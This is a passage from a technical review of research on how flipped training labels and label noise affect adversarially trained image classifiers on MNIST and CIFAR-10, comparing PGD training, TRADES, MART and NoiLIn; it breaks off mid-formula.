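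Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that adversarially trained linear classifiers can overfit noisy data and still have nearly the lowest possible clean and adversarial error. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, object that this work doesn't show that the trained classifier fits its training data robustly. They prove a stronger result for two-layer networks on data from two clusters with some labels flipped. Adversarial training brings the robust training loss down to nearly zero, even with the flipped labels included, and the robust test error comes close to the flip rate. Since the test labels are flipped at the same rate, the network makes almost no mistakes about the true classes.

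If this were typical, the central argument for the view would fail, because a robust network could memorise every flip. But the result requires a low flip rate, a moderate attack radius and at least on the order of n² input dimensions for n training examples. For 50,000 examples, that is 2.5 billion dimensions, ignoring constant factors, or about 800,000 times as many as CIFAR-10 has. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a simplified transformer, but their data has noise in the inputs and no flipped labels.

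The proofs are consistent with one another because they make different assumptions about how far apart the training points are relative to the attack radius. Real image datasets satisfy neither set of assumptions, so experiments have to settle the question.

### Random flips compared with the worst poisoning

Paleka and Sanyal show that random label flips can damage robustness almost as much as deliberate poisoning. They compare a poisoner, who adds ηm wrongly labelled points of their choice to a training set of size m, with a process that flips each label in a training set of size T with probability η. For each, they consider the lowest adversarial error that any classifier fitting all the labels could have. This error is at least half as large with random flips as with the poisoner, provided that the attack radius is doubled for random flips and T is of the order of m log m.

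The extra data matters because a poisoner can place one flip in each region worth attacking, while random flips have to land in all those regions by chance. When m is 50,000, log m is about 11, so random noise at the same flip rate may need roughly 11 times as many flips. The comparison also covers only the robust accuracy of classifiers that fit every label. It gives no reason to expect random flips to match chosen ones in lowering clean accuracy, or in ruining one class as the 48 relabelled truck clips did.

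Ordinary labelling mistakes seem to reduce robustness less than random flips do. Paleka and Sanyal trained a ResNet-34 on a version of CIFAR-10 in which three people labelled each picture and the majority vote was wrong about 9% of the time. After fitting all those labels, the network was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels, whereas random flips at the same rate made it noticeably less robust. Random flips were also more harmful on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, where about 40% of the human labels were wrong.

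The pictures that people mislabelled tended to be unusual, and a network classifies such pictures correctly only if it has trained on them. Few test pictures resemble them, so learning their wrong labels makes the network vulnerable to attack on little of the data. Experiments with random flips may therefore overstate how much human labelling errors harm robustness.

### What happened on MNIST

Sanyal and colleagues tested the prediction about robust accuracy on the full MNIST dataset. They gave random labels to a varying share of the training images, trained a convolutional network on the training set in the standard way for 60 epochs (passes through the data), and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD. As the share of random labels grew, adversarial error rose sharply, while clean error rose much more slowly. In a simpler task with only two digits, most of the adversarial examples lay close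 to mislabelled training points in the network's feature space, as the theorem's proof suggests.

They then compared standard and adversarial training directly, with random labels on 15% of the MNIST training set. The standard network fitted every label. The adversarially trained one, with an attack radius of 0.3, misclassified 997 training examples, 994 of which had randomised labels.

This test is good evidence that adversarial training fits flipped labels less readily than correct ones, but the network still memorised most of the flips. If the test used all 60,000 training pictures, it redrew 9,000 labels and changed about 8,100 of them, a flip rate of 13.5%. The adversarially trained network left at most 994 of these flips unfitted, or about 12%, and learned the rest. In the example with 100 balls, a classifier that fitted 88% of the flips would have almost no robust accuracy. Either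 this network was vulnerable near many of the flips it had learned, or MNIST pictures are far enough apart for it to learn most flips robustly.

Sanyal and colleagues also found wrong labels in the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets. Networks trained with PGD or TRADES failed to fit any of the mislabeled examples shown in the paper, while standard networks fitted them all. The researchers seem to have found these examples by inspecting the robust networks' training errors. If so, the robust networks were bound to have missed every one. The finding that so many of those errors came from wrong labels is still informative.

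No direct replication of the 15% test seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest independent check dates from 2021.

### How correct neighbours smooth out a flip

Zhu and colleagues attribute the unfitted labels to what they call the smoothing effect of adversarial training. For example, suppose three training points lie on a line at −1, 0 and 1. All three are cats, but the label at 0 has been flipped to "truck". Adversarial training with radius ε pushes the network to give each point's label everywhere within ε of that point.

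With ε = 0.4, the three intervals don't overlap, so the network can fit all three labels robustly by predicting "truck" between −0.4 and 0.4 and "cat" within 0.4 of the other two points.

With ε = 0.6, the flipped point's interval runs from −0.6 to 0.6 and overlaps both neighbours' intervals. Predicting "truck" throughout this interval would make the network robust on one mislabelled example but no longer robust on two correctly labelled ones. If the network predicted "truck" only between −0.4 and 0.4, PGD would find a point such as 0.5, where the prediction is "cat", and the flipped example would still count as an error. Ignoring the flipped label therefore gives the lowest adversarial training error.

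With ε = 1, the neighbours' intervals reach the flipped point. A network that fits the two correct examples robustly must output "cat" there, so it can't fit the flipped label even on the unmodified input.

Zhu and colleagues showed the same thing on a two-dimensional dataset with two flipped labels. A standard network formed a small island of wrong predictions around each flipped point. With PGD training, the islands shrank as the number of attack steps increased from one to three, and disappeared at four.

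The islands can't be drawn for CIFAR-10, so they measured how certain the networks were near flipped examples. They sampled 100 points in a small box around each one and computed the entropy of the predictions, which is low when a network is confident of a single class. At flip rates of 20% and 40%, the adversarially trained network had higher entropy throughout training than the standard one, whose entropy fell quickly after epoch 60. This fits the smoothing account, but adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident about CIFAR-10 images in general, so part of the difference would probably appear around correctly labelled examples too.

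Overlapping intervals can't be the whole explanation for real pictures. At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, the boxes around two pictures overlap only if no pixel value differs between them by more than 16. Two photographs of cats almost always differ by more than that in at least one pixel value. The same is true of handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3, since one stray stroke changes some pixels from black to white. Both datasets are therefore like the line with ε = 0.4, where nothing prevents a network from fitting every flip robustly.

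If smoothing happens on these datasets, it must come from how networks generalise. A network that learns to answer "cat" throughout the boxes around thousands of cats probably learns features that also apply in the box around a mislabelled cat, and an exception for a whole box is harder to learn than one for a single point. On this account, adversarial training slows the memorisation of flipped labels but doesn't prevent it, which would explain why the MNIST network learned most of them.

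### Standard and adversarial training at 20% and 40% flips

Zhu and colleagues compared standard and adversarial training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 over 100 epochs. They tracked accuracy separately for correctly labelled and flipped training examples, counting a flipped example as fitted when the network gave the wrong label. In standard training, accuracy on the two groups differed early on, but the network learned the flips rapidly after epoch 60, and the gap had closed by epoch 100. In adversarial training, the network learned the flips more slowly, and a large gap remained at the end.

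The gap under adversarial training was wider on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. That is hard to reconcile with the 15% test, in which an adversarially trained network learned about seven-eighths of the flipped labels on MNIST. The two groups used different training settings, and a longer run or a more flexible network might explain the difference.

Clean test accuracy followed a similar pattern. Standard networks improved and then got worse as they learned the flips, declining more steeply with 40% of labels flipped than with 20%. Adversarially trained networks declined much less or not at all. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network did about as well with flips as without them, but on CIFAR-10 flips still lowered its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues recommend filtering out suspect labels in addition to adversarial training.

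This is the most direct evidence that adversarial training reduces the harm from flips. MNIST is an easy dataset, though, and the remaining damage on CIFAR-10 is a better guide to results on harder ones. The flip rates are also high. At 1% or 2%, a standard network loses so little accuracy that preventing all memorisation could recover only about a point. The comparison also depends on when training ends, because standard training looks much better if it stops before epoch 60.

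*NoiLIn*, a method that adds random label flips during adversarial training, provides some indirect support. It draws new flips in every epoch and raises the flip rate once robust overfitting begins, which is when robust test accuracy starts to fall as training continues. The added flips greatly reduced robust overfitting and improved the results of several existing methods. An adversarially trained network can evidently tolerate many wrong labels under these conditions. The support is indirect because a poisoned training set has the same wrong labels in every epoch, while those in *NoiLIn* keep changing, so the network has little chance to memorise any one of them.

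### The cost in rare but correct examples

A training algorithm cannot directly distinguish a mislabelled picture from a correctly labelled but unusual one. A cat with the label "dog" and a dog of an unusual breed both look unlike the other dogs, and a network has to memorise either one to fit its label. If adversarial training makes memorisation harder, it should keep the network from fitting useful examples as well as harmful ones.

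Sanyal and colleagues argue that this is part of the reason why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. They give figures for a ResNet-50 trained without any added flips, where the attack radius limits the total Euclidean size of the change rather than the change to each pixel:

| Attack radius | Clean test accuracy | Clean training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 95.25% | 99.98% |
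| 0.25 | 92.77% | 97.23% |
| 1.0 | 81.62% | 86.03% |

Training and test accuracy fall by nearly the same amount, 14.0 and 13.6 points at the largest radius. The network trained at that radius fails to fit about 7,000 of the 50,000 training pictures. Standard image datasets don't contain nearly that many wrong labels, so most of the labels it fails to fit must be correct. If it had mainly failed to fit wrong labels, its test accuracy should have fallen much less.

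The discarded examples tend to be unusual. Sanyal and colleagues measured self-influence, which is how much more often networks classify a training picture correctly when they have trained on it. On CIFAR-10, the pictures that an adversarially trained network failed to fit had higher self-influence than their classes as a whole. They also found test pictures that the robust network got wrong and that closely resembled a training picture it had failed to fit, while a standard network got both right. They picked these pairs by hand, so the pairs show that the effect exists but not how common it is. Rare pictures may account for only part of the 13.6 points, since a robust network also can't use some features that help with ordinary pictures.

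Zhu and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they tried to use adversarial training to detect flips. For each training example, they counted the PGD steps needed to move the network's prediction away from the given label. Flipped examples usually needed very few steps. The count separated flipped from correct labels better than the loss did, even with 40% pair flips, where the losses of the two groups overlapped. But correctly labelled pictures with odd shapes or confusing backgrounds also had low counts. Their tool for correcting labels changed a label only if the example had both a low count and a high loss. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a survey of research on memorisation, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) complain more generally that existing frameworks treat unusual examples and wrong labels as the same thing, although a good method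 would learn the unusual examples and ignore the wrong labels.

There is also evidence that adversarial training doesn't discard rare examples if it runs for long enough. In *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained networks with PGD on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs. About 40% of the training pictures were atypical, by a score similar to self-influence, and the networks learned to classify nearly all of them correctly. Learning these raised clean accuracy on similar test pictures to almost 40%, but robust accuracy on those test pictures stayed at about 10% throughout.

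The atypical pictures also harmed adversarially trained networks. A ResNet-18 trained without them had a clean accuracy of 92% and a robust accuracy of 52% on typical test pictures, compared with 85% and 44% when Xu and colleagues included them all. Standard training showed no such loss. CIFAR-100 has few wrong labels, but a plate that looks like an apple can mislead a network in much the same way as an apple labelled "plate". The result is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that adversarial training protects against flipped labels. That protection depends on the network not fitting bad examples, but these networks eventually fitted almost all of their training examples and lost more accuracy as a result than standard ones.

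Even where the protection works, a less sensitive network isn't necessarily more accurate. Suppose a standard network starts at 95.25% accuracy and loses 0.6 points for each percentage point of flipped labels, the slope from Lemire Paquin and colleagues' experiment, while adversarially trained networks lose nothing, which is more than anyone has shown on CIFAR-10. The network trained at radius 0.25 would overtake the standard one at a flip rate of about 4%, and the network trained at radius 1.0 only at about 23%. These figures are rough because the slope comes from a different network, but at a flip rate of 1% or 2% the standard network would almost certainly still have the higher clean accuracy.

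## The case that adversarially trained networks are more sensitive

Adversarial training can make a flipped label harder to learn but more harmful once learned, because the network then gives the wrong answer throughout a box around the mislabeled picture, rather than at little more than a point. Whether this larger region lowers accuracy depends on how many other pictures fall inside it.

### A wrong box instead of a wrong point

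In the earlier example, three cats lie at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, the label at 0 is flipped to "truck", and the attack radius is 0.4. Suppose the test points are all cats and are spread evenly between −1 and 1.

A standard network that predicts "truck" only in a tiny region around 0 classifies almost every test point correctly. An adversary can push a test point into that region if it starts within 0.4 of 0, as 40% of them do, so the network's robust error is about 40%. An adversarially trained network that has fitted the flipped label predicts "truck" from −0.4 to 0.4, so it misclassifies 40% of the test points even without an attack. An adversary can make it misclassify any point between −0.8 and 0.8, so its robust error is 80%.

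The network can fit the flip this way only because the correct neighbours are more than 2ε away, so their boxes don't overlap with the flipped one. If they were closer, the smoothing effect would usually prevent the network from fitting the flip. On this argument, adversarial training should protect against flips where the data are crowded and could worsen their effects where the data are sparse.

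### CIFAR-10 is sparse

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far each training picture lies from the nearest one with a different label. They defined the distance between two pictures as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then gave every picture a random label and measured again. Their datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of a large photograph collection.

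| Dataset | 2ε | Smallest distance, true labels | Smallest distance, random labels | Average distance, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.231 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.125 | 0.476 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.012 | 0.259 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.000 | 0.485 |

The true-label figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures.

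On the 0 to 255 scale, the boxes around two CIFAR-10 pictures overlap if the pictures are less than 16 apart. The closest pair with different random labels was 32 apart, and the average picture was about 121 from its nearest differently labelled neighbour. A tenth of all pairs share a random label by chance, so one labelling could have missed a closer pair, but there can't be many. A network can therefore fit the boxes around mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures. MNIST is less clear-cut. At the radius of 0.3 that Sanyal and colleagues used, boxes overlap if the pictures are less than 0.6 apart, so a few flipped pictures would conflict with a neighbour, though the average picture would not.

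Yang and colleagues also prove that a perfectly robust classifier exists whenever differently labelled pictures are at least 2r apart. The classifier gives each input the label of the nearest training picture. If a training picture is moved by less than r, it is still within r of its original position and more than r from any picture with a different label, so the classifier still labels it correctly. They state the theorem for true classes, but the proof also works when the labels are wrong. So some classifier can robustly fit all 50,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures at any radius below about 16, which is twice the usual radius.

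However, the same measurements weaken the argument from the line. A wrong box directly lowers clean accuracy only if a test picture lies within 8 of the flipped training picture, and robust accuracy only if one lies within 16. With random labels, the closest test and training pictures with different labels were 25 apart. If the wrong label did not spread beyond the box, it would therefore hardly lower either accuracy.

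Any harm on CIFAR-10 has to come from the wrong answer spreading beyond the box of allowed changes around the mislabelled picture, which is plausible. A standard network can fit a flipped label using a pattern in a few pixels that no other picture shares, whereas an adversarially trained network needs features that survive every change within the box, and other pictures are more likely to share those. This could explain why the atypical pictures in Xu and colleagues' experiment lowered accuracy on typical pictures for adversarially trained networks but not for standard ones.

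### Why TRADES learns random labels and PGD training does not

Real networks can fit large numbers of wrongly labelled boxes. Dong and colleagues trained a network with TRADES on completely random labels, without data augmentation or other regularisation, and it reached 99.6% robust accuracy on the training set. On the test set, its robust accuracy was 0.15% and its clean accuracy was 9.8%, about what guessing would give.

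When training included the ordinary measures of randomly cropping and mirroring pictures and penalising large weights, clean training accuracy stayed above 99%, but robust training accuracy fell to 69.6%. Dong and colleagues conclude that such measures don't significantly affect memorisation, but the 30-point drop suggests that they do hinder robust memorisation, at least within the same training time.

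PGD training failed to fit random labels at every attack radius of 2 or more, but succeeded at 1. Larger networks, other optimisers, other learning rates and a one-step attack didn't help. Overlap between the boxes of allowed perturbations around training images can't explain the failure, since TRADES fitted much larger boxes at radii of 8 and 16.

Dong and colleagues blame an unstable gradient. Let J(θ) be the loss on the worst picture in the box and L(θ) the loss on the original picture. Assume that moving a picture by a distance d changes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights by at most Kd. The worst picture is at most ε away, so the gradients of J and L differ by at most εK. Comparing two sets of weights brings in that difference twice:

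‖∇J(θ₁) − ∇J(θ₂)‖ ≤ ‖∇L(θ₁) − ∇L(θ₂)‖ + 2εK.

When θ₁ and θ₂ are nearly the same, the first term on the right almost vanishes, but 2εK does not. A tiny weight update can move the worst-case image to a different corner of the box, and the next gradient may point in a very different direction. The inequality allows such jumps but doesn't show that they happen, so the researchers also measured the gradients. When the weights changed slightly, the PGD gradient changed abruptly, while the TRADES gradient changed smoothly.

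In TRADES, the loss on the original picture dominates early training. For about the first 25 epochs, the network learned the random labels on unmodified pictures while its robust training accuracy stayed flat. The consistency term later extended those answers through the boxes. To check this account, Dong and colleagues trained a network on

(1 − γ) · (loss on the original picture) + γ · (loss on the worst picture),

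raising γ slowly from 0 to 1. The network learned the random labels, even though the objective at the end is plain PGD training. This is good evidence that PGD training fails because of how it starts, and that the network has room for the flips.

PGD training broke down at 80% label noise, where the gradients from correctly labelled pictures were no larger than those from wrongly labelled ones. At 5%, the correct labels far outnumber the wrong ones, and training gets past the unstable start. This failure therefore offers little protection at realistic flip rates.

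Between these extremes, the gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily as label noise increased. This gap grows in any network that fits wrong labels, so the result doesn't show that label noise harms adversarial training more than standard training.

### Label noise without any flips

Adversarial training may also produce wrong labels by itself. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, point out that PGD changes the picture but keeps the label. If the change makes a cat look slightly like a dog, the right label for the new picture might be "90% cat, 10% dog", but the network still trains on "cat".

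They derive a lower bound on the share of wrong labels, pₑ, in a training set of N perturbed pictures. Let q be the average probability that the assigned label is right for the original picture. With probability at least 1 − δ,

pₑ ≥ (ε/2)(1 − q)(σₘ/B) − (ε²/4)σ_M − √(log(2/δ)/(2N)).

B limits how steeply the true label probability changes near a picture, and σₘ and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvature of that probability within the box. At small radii, the bound rises with the attack radius and the ambiguity of the data. For 50,000 pictures and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.006, so the bound is informative only if the other terms total more than that. If every original picture is unambiguous, q is 1 and the bound is uninformative. This version also assumes that the attacker knows the true label probabilities, and the bound for a realistic attacker has additional error terms.

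This kind of noise differs from label flipping because each perturbed cat image in the example keeps the label "cat", which is still its most likely class. A network that learns such labels becomes overconfident near the boundaries between classes, but it doesn't learn to classify some cats as trucks.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea. Dong, Liu and Shang perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures once, using an adversarially trained network, and then ran standard training on the results without perturbing them again. At a radius of 16, the test error fell and then rose clearly as training continued. It didn't rise when they trained on the unmodified pictures, or on pictures with Gaussian noise at a radius of 80. The overfitting therefore depends on the direction of the perturbation, as it should if the cause is a mismatch between picture and label.

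### Robust overfitting

Both Dong papers use these mismatched labels to explain robust overfitting. In a ResNet-18 that Dong and colleagues trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 52.6% to 44.9% at the end of training, while clean accuracy rose from 83.8% to 84.8% over the same period.

Their explanation is that some pictures lie close to a class boundary, where no network should be fully confident throughout the box, but late in training the network memorises the full-confidence labels anyway. Two findings support this. Robust overfitting disappeared at small attack radii, where the original labels fit the perturbed pictures better. Two networks with different random starts also largely agreed on which training pictures were hard (rank correlation 0.85), so the difficulty seems to come from the pictures rather than from how one network was trained.

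They then penalised the network for moving away from a running average of its earlier predictions on the same picture. The best robust accuracy rose to 55.8%, and the final accuracy was only a point lower. Discouraging memorisation therefore helped, although the penalty may have other effects.

Dong, Liu and Shang found the same dependence on the attack radius, and that robust overfitting was milder on a subset of images that an ensemble of networks classified confidently. With a large network and far longer training, robust test error began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. Standard networks often show this second descent only when a substantial share of the labels are wrong.

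If an adversarially trained network already has to cope with noise of this kind, flipped labels add to it. If the perturbations do as much harm as a 10% flip rate, flipping 5% of the labels raises the effective rate to 14.5%. The added flips reduce accuracy more than they would in standard training only if accuracy falls faster at higher flip rates. In Lemire Paquin and colleagues' standard network, accuracy fell by about 0.6 points for each percentage point of flip rate up to 40%, and by 0.9 points from there to 60%, so a shift of ten percentage points near the bottom of the range would probably make little difference. This extra noise is a reason to expect robust overfitting, but only a weak reason to expect greater sensitivity to a few flips.

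### Shuffling the labels of the hardest pictures

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to real label flipping. Lee and Chung first looked for CIFAR-10 training pictures that adversarially trained networks can't learn robustly. They trained 60 ResNet-18s (six methods, ten random seeds each) and took each network at the epoch when its robust test accuracy was highest. Under attack, all 60 networks misclassified 5,217 of the training pictures and correctly classified another 21,899.

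The hard pictures aren't simply mislabelled ones, since their number depends on the size of the network and heavily on the attack radius. A small network, MobileNet-V2, had 8,979 of them, and a large one, WRN-34-10, had 1,559. For the ResNet-18, the number rose from 38 at a radius of 2 to 642 at 4, 2,518 at 6 and 7,865 at 10, which fits the argument that larger boxes make more of the original labels unsuitable.

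Lee and Chung then shuffled the labels of the hard pictures at random and trained a new ResNet-18 with PGD. If they used the whole training set, about 9% of its labels were flipped. The network reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the shuffled pictures, measured against their new labels. Its robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it did with the correct labels. When they shuffled the labels of an equal number of easy pictures instead, the network generalised much worse.

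The result counts against the view that adversarial training protects a network by leaving flipped labels unfitted. PGD training fitted almost all of the flips, throughout the box of allowed perturbations around each picture. Zhu and colleagues' networks had still not fitted many flips after 100 epochs, but Lee and Chung trained for 200, which may explain the difference. Hard pictures are also probably the easiest to memorise with a wrong label, because they have few similar neighbours to pull the prediction back towards the correct one. An easily recognised picture of a cat labelled "truck" might remain unfitted for longer.

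The result counts just as much against the claim that every fitted flip does extra damage. Fitting random labels on the hard pictures reduced robust accuracy no more than fitting the true ones. The network apparently learned nothing useful from those pictures either way. The harmful flips were on easy pictures, and random flipping produces many more of those. Of 500 random flips in CIFAR-10, about 52 would land on the hard pictures and about 219 on the pictures that all 60 networks got right. An attacker who wants to harm a robust network should presumably avoid the hard pictures. Lee and Chung didn't run the same test with standard training, so the result doesn't show which kind of network loses more.

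They also offer a theory of why memorising hard pictures does harm. In a simplified two-layer network, the easy examples share a feature that the network learns early, and their gradients then fade. The hard examples depend on a feature that the network can't represent, so their gradients persist until the network fits them using random noise in the input. An adversary can then exploit the memorised noise. The robust test error approaches zero without hard examples, but even a few raise it to at least about 50%, the error rate of guessing between the two classes.

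A flipped label should behave similarly, since no shared feature explains it. But memorised noise is especially dangerous in the theorem's setting, because the attack during training can change only the useful feature, while the attack at test time can also change the noise. A network trained against the test-time attack might have learned to resist it.

### Does each flip cost more because robust learning needs more data?

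Another argument is based on how much data training requires. Yang and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues, who constructed a linear classification problem in which robust accuracy requires more training examples than clean accuracy. If an adversarially trained network has too little data and a standard one has plenty, losing 5% of the correct labels should hurt the adversarially trained network more.

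The networks that Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 do look short of data. The standard network had a clean accuracy of 100% on the training set and 93.8% on the test set. With PGD training, these figures were 99.8% and 83.5%, and robust accuracy fell from about 93% on the training set to 43.5% on the test set. A network of the same design reached 99.99% robust accuracy on the test images when it was trained on them too, so lack of capacity doesn't explain the drop. Robust classifiers exist, but they are hard to find from 50,000 examples.

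As a rough estimate, suppose that every test error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, and that flipping a label does as much harm as deleting the example. Flipping 5% of the labels then multiplies each error by 1/√0.95, or about 1.026.

| Measure | Error without flips | Extra error at a 5% flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network, clean | 6.2% | 0.16 points |
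| PGD-trained network, clean | 16.5% | 0.43 points |
| PGD-trained network, robust | 56.5% | 1.47 points |

The PGD-trained network has the larger absolute drop in clean accuracy and a much larger one in robust accuracy. All three error rates grow by the same proportion, but only because the calculation assumes they do. The argument supports greater sensitivity by that measure only if robust learning also improves faster as data are added, which a need for more data doesn't by itself imply. Real label flips mislead the network as well as removing information, so these figures are probably too low.

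The prediction about clean accuracy is the weaker one. Schmidt and colleagues' result concerns robust accuracy, and the larger clean gap on CIFAR-10 doesn't appear on every dataset. On MNIST, the smaller of two networks that Yang and colleagues tested had a gap of 0.8 points between clean training and test accuracy after standard training and 0.7 after PGD training. Extra clean losses there wouldn't follow from the argument. Even on CIFAR-10, part of the gap depends on the training method. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, cut the robust gap of one TRADES network from 42.7 to 26.5 points without new data.

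Robust overfitting also suggests that memorisation mainly harms robust accuracy. Lee and Chung found that a PGD-trained network classified 10.2% of test images correctly under attack at its best epoch but not at its last, and 3.3% at its last but not at its best. The final network still classified more than 95% of the first group correctly without an attack, but almost none at the full attack radius.

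However, *NoiLIn* reports that Alayrac and colleagues found in 2019 that wrong labels reduce both clean and robust accuracy in adversarially trained networks, but reduce robust accuracy less. That may partly reflect how they measured the loss, since robust accuracy starts lower and has less room to fall. It may also be that random flips, which mostly land on fairly easy pictures, damage the features that clean accuracy depends on, while memorising hard pictures does not. Xu and colleagues' experiment with atypical pictures also suggests that the harm isn't confined to robust accuracy.

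### Flips that improve robust accuracy

*NoiLIn* found that adding wrong labels can improve adversarial training, which is evidence against the view that they are especially harmful to it. The method changes which labels are flipped every epoch, starting at a flip rate of 5% that can rise to 60% for PGD training. On CIFAR-10, the added flips raised a large PGD-trained network's final robust accuracy from 45.3% to 50.6%, measured with AutoAttack, a demanding combination of several attacks. At the best epoch, the gain was only 1.4 points, so most of the benefit came from preventing robust overfitting. Final clean accuracy fell slightly, from 87.1% to 86.4%.

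PGD training uses the label twice, first to search for the worst picture and then to update the weights. The researchers also tested flipped labels in each role separately. When they used the flipped label only for the search and the correct label for the update, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell. For a cat labeled "truck", the search makes the picture as unlike a truck as possible, which usually moves it further into the region that the network already classifies as "cat". The result is close to an ordinary cat picture, so training on it prepares the network less well for real attacks. When they used the flipped label only for the weight update, robust overfitting shrank, and using it for both gave similar results.

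A real label-flipping attack uses the wrong label for both jobs, so *NoiLIn* is good evidence that wrong labels don't inevitably ruin adversarial training. But the labels in *NoiLIn* change during training, which makes a large difference. At a constant flip rate of 30% over 120 epochs, a cat picture would have the label "cat" about 84 times and each wrong label about four times, so the correct label would easily predominate. If an attacker flipped the label to "truck", the picture would have that label in all 120 epochs.

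A comparison with label smoothing supports this. Label smoothing gives every picture a fixed mixture of labels, such as 90% "cat" with the other 10% divided among the remaining classes, which is close to the average of randomly flipped labels. In a ResNet-18, robust accuracy still fell from 48.6% to 43.4% by the end of training with smoothing, but only from 48.7% to 47.9% with flips that changed during training.

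In further tests on training sets that already had between 5% and 50% of their labels permanently flipped, adding temporary flips improved on plain adversarial training at every rate. Temporary flips make any single label harder to memorise, so they can apparently help a network that memorises permanent ones.

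## How flip rate, stopping time and training method change the comparison

A flipped label does most of its harm once a network has fitted it, so a comparison of standard and adversarial training depends on how many flips each network has fitted when its accuracy is measured. Early in training, neither has fitted many, and both should lose little accuracy. Later, the standard network may have fitted most of the flips while the adversarially trained one has not, and the standard network should then lose more accuracy. If training continues until both have fitted them, the adversarially trained network could lose more, because its wrong answers may cover wider regions of the input space.

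These periods also depend on the attack radius and the training method. A larger radius should delay when the network fits the flipped labels. TRADES should fit them sooner than PGD training does, because it learns the unmodified images first.

The choice between clean and robust accuracy can by itself determine which network looks more sensitive to label noise. *Outlier Robust Adversarial Training* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that, even without flips, a small standard network on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of only 6.8% at a radius of 8, compared with 33.3% with PGD training. The standard network can't lose more than 6.8 points, so the adversarially trained one will usually show the larger absolute drop. Clean accuracy is a fairer basis for comparing the two, and robust accuracy is more useful for comparing adversarial methods with each other.

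### PGD training, TRADES and MART at 20% and 40% flips

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Nrat*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with labels flipped at random at rates of 0%, 20% and 40%. They compared PGD training and TRADES with MART, which treats training images differently if the network misclassifies them. They used an attack radius of 8 and measured robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD.

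| Method and epoch | Clean, 0% | Clean, 20% | Clean, 40% | Robust, 0% | Robust, 20% | Robust, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, best | 86.2% | 81.8% | 77.3% | 51.8% | 49.9% | 48.0% |
| PGD, last | 85.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% | 44.3% | 32.2% | 29.8% |
| TRADES, best | 86.7% | 81.4% | 75.8% | 60.0% | 56.7% | 54.8% |
| TRADES, last | 86.7% | 74.8% | 60.2% | 55.6% | 39.7% | 26.1% |
| MART, best | 86.7% | 79.0% | 75.0% | 50.1% | 48.0% | 45.8% |
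| MART, last | 86.7% | 74.1% | 54.5% | 45.3% | 37.1% | 22.9% |

PGD training lost the least clean accuracy at both flip rates, regardless of which epoch is used. With 40% of labels flipped, it had lost about 17 points by the last epoch, compared with 26 for TRADES and 32 for MART. This fits the prediction that TRADES learns flipped labels more readily.

MART's large loss is probably caused by its objective, which adds a penalty on the most probable class other than the given label. Suppose a cat is labelled "truck", and the network gives its perturbed picture a 98% probability of "cat" and 1% of "truck". The ordinary cross-entropy is 4.6, and MART adds another 3.9 for the confidence in "cat", even though "cat" is correct. Chen and colleagues make the more general point that when labels are wrong, a picture the network seems to misclassify may in fact be classified correctly.

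Chen and colleagues used smaller learning rates at some flip rates to stop training from collapsing, so part of each drop in these results may come from the learning rate. Their AutoAttack figures also look unreliable, because their own method scores 46.3% without flips and 55.4% with 20% of the labels flipped. The experiment didn't include a network trained the standard way, so it can't show whether adversarial training loses more or less than standard training.

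### Choosing the epoch can reverse a ranking

At a 40% flip rate, TRADES has 6.8 points higher robust accuracy than PGD training at the best epoch, but 3.7 points lower at the last epoch. The choice of epoch can also change which method is more sensitive to label noise. At a 20% flip rate, MART loses slightly more robust accuracy than PGD training at the best epoch, but less at the last epoch (8 points versus 12).

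The reversals are possible because networks usually memorise flipped labels late in training, so stopping early avoids much of the damage. Results from the final epoch mostly show how readily each method memorises those labels without early stopping. It is reasonable to measure networks at either their best or their final epoch, but comparing one network's best epoch with another's last is not useful.

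Early stopping also preserves more accuracy when labels are flipped. Without flips, the clean accuracy of the PGD-trained network barely changed between the best and last epochs, while its robust accuracy fell by 7.5 points. With 20% flips, clean accuracy fell by 4.9 points and robust accuracy by 17.7. Chen and colleagues call this "double overfitting". Zhu and colleagues saw little or no such decline in clean accuracy at the same flip rates, but they stopped at 100 epochs. Chen and colleagues trained for longer, which may explain much of the disagreement.

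A comparison of networks at their best epochs should also state whether "best" refers to clean or robust accuracy. *Soften to Defend* (2024) notes that the epoch with the best robust accuracy often isn't the one with the best clean accuracy. If an experimenter stops the standard network at its clean peak and the adversarially trained one at its robust peak, comparing their clean accuracy slightly favours the standard network.

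Someone with a poisoned dataset may have no correctly labelled pictures to choose an epoch with. Random flips are a smaller obstacle than they seem. If a network's clean accuracy is A, and the validation labels have a flip rate of η spread evenly over C classes, the network should agree with a share

(1 − η)A + η(1 − A)/(C − 1)

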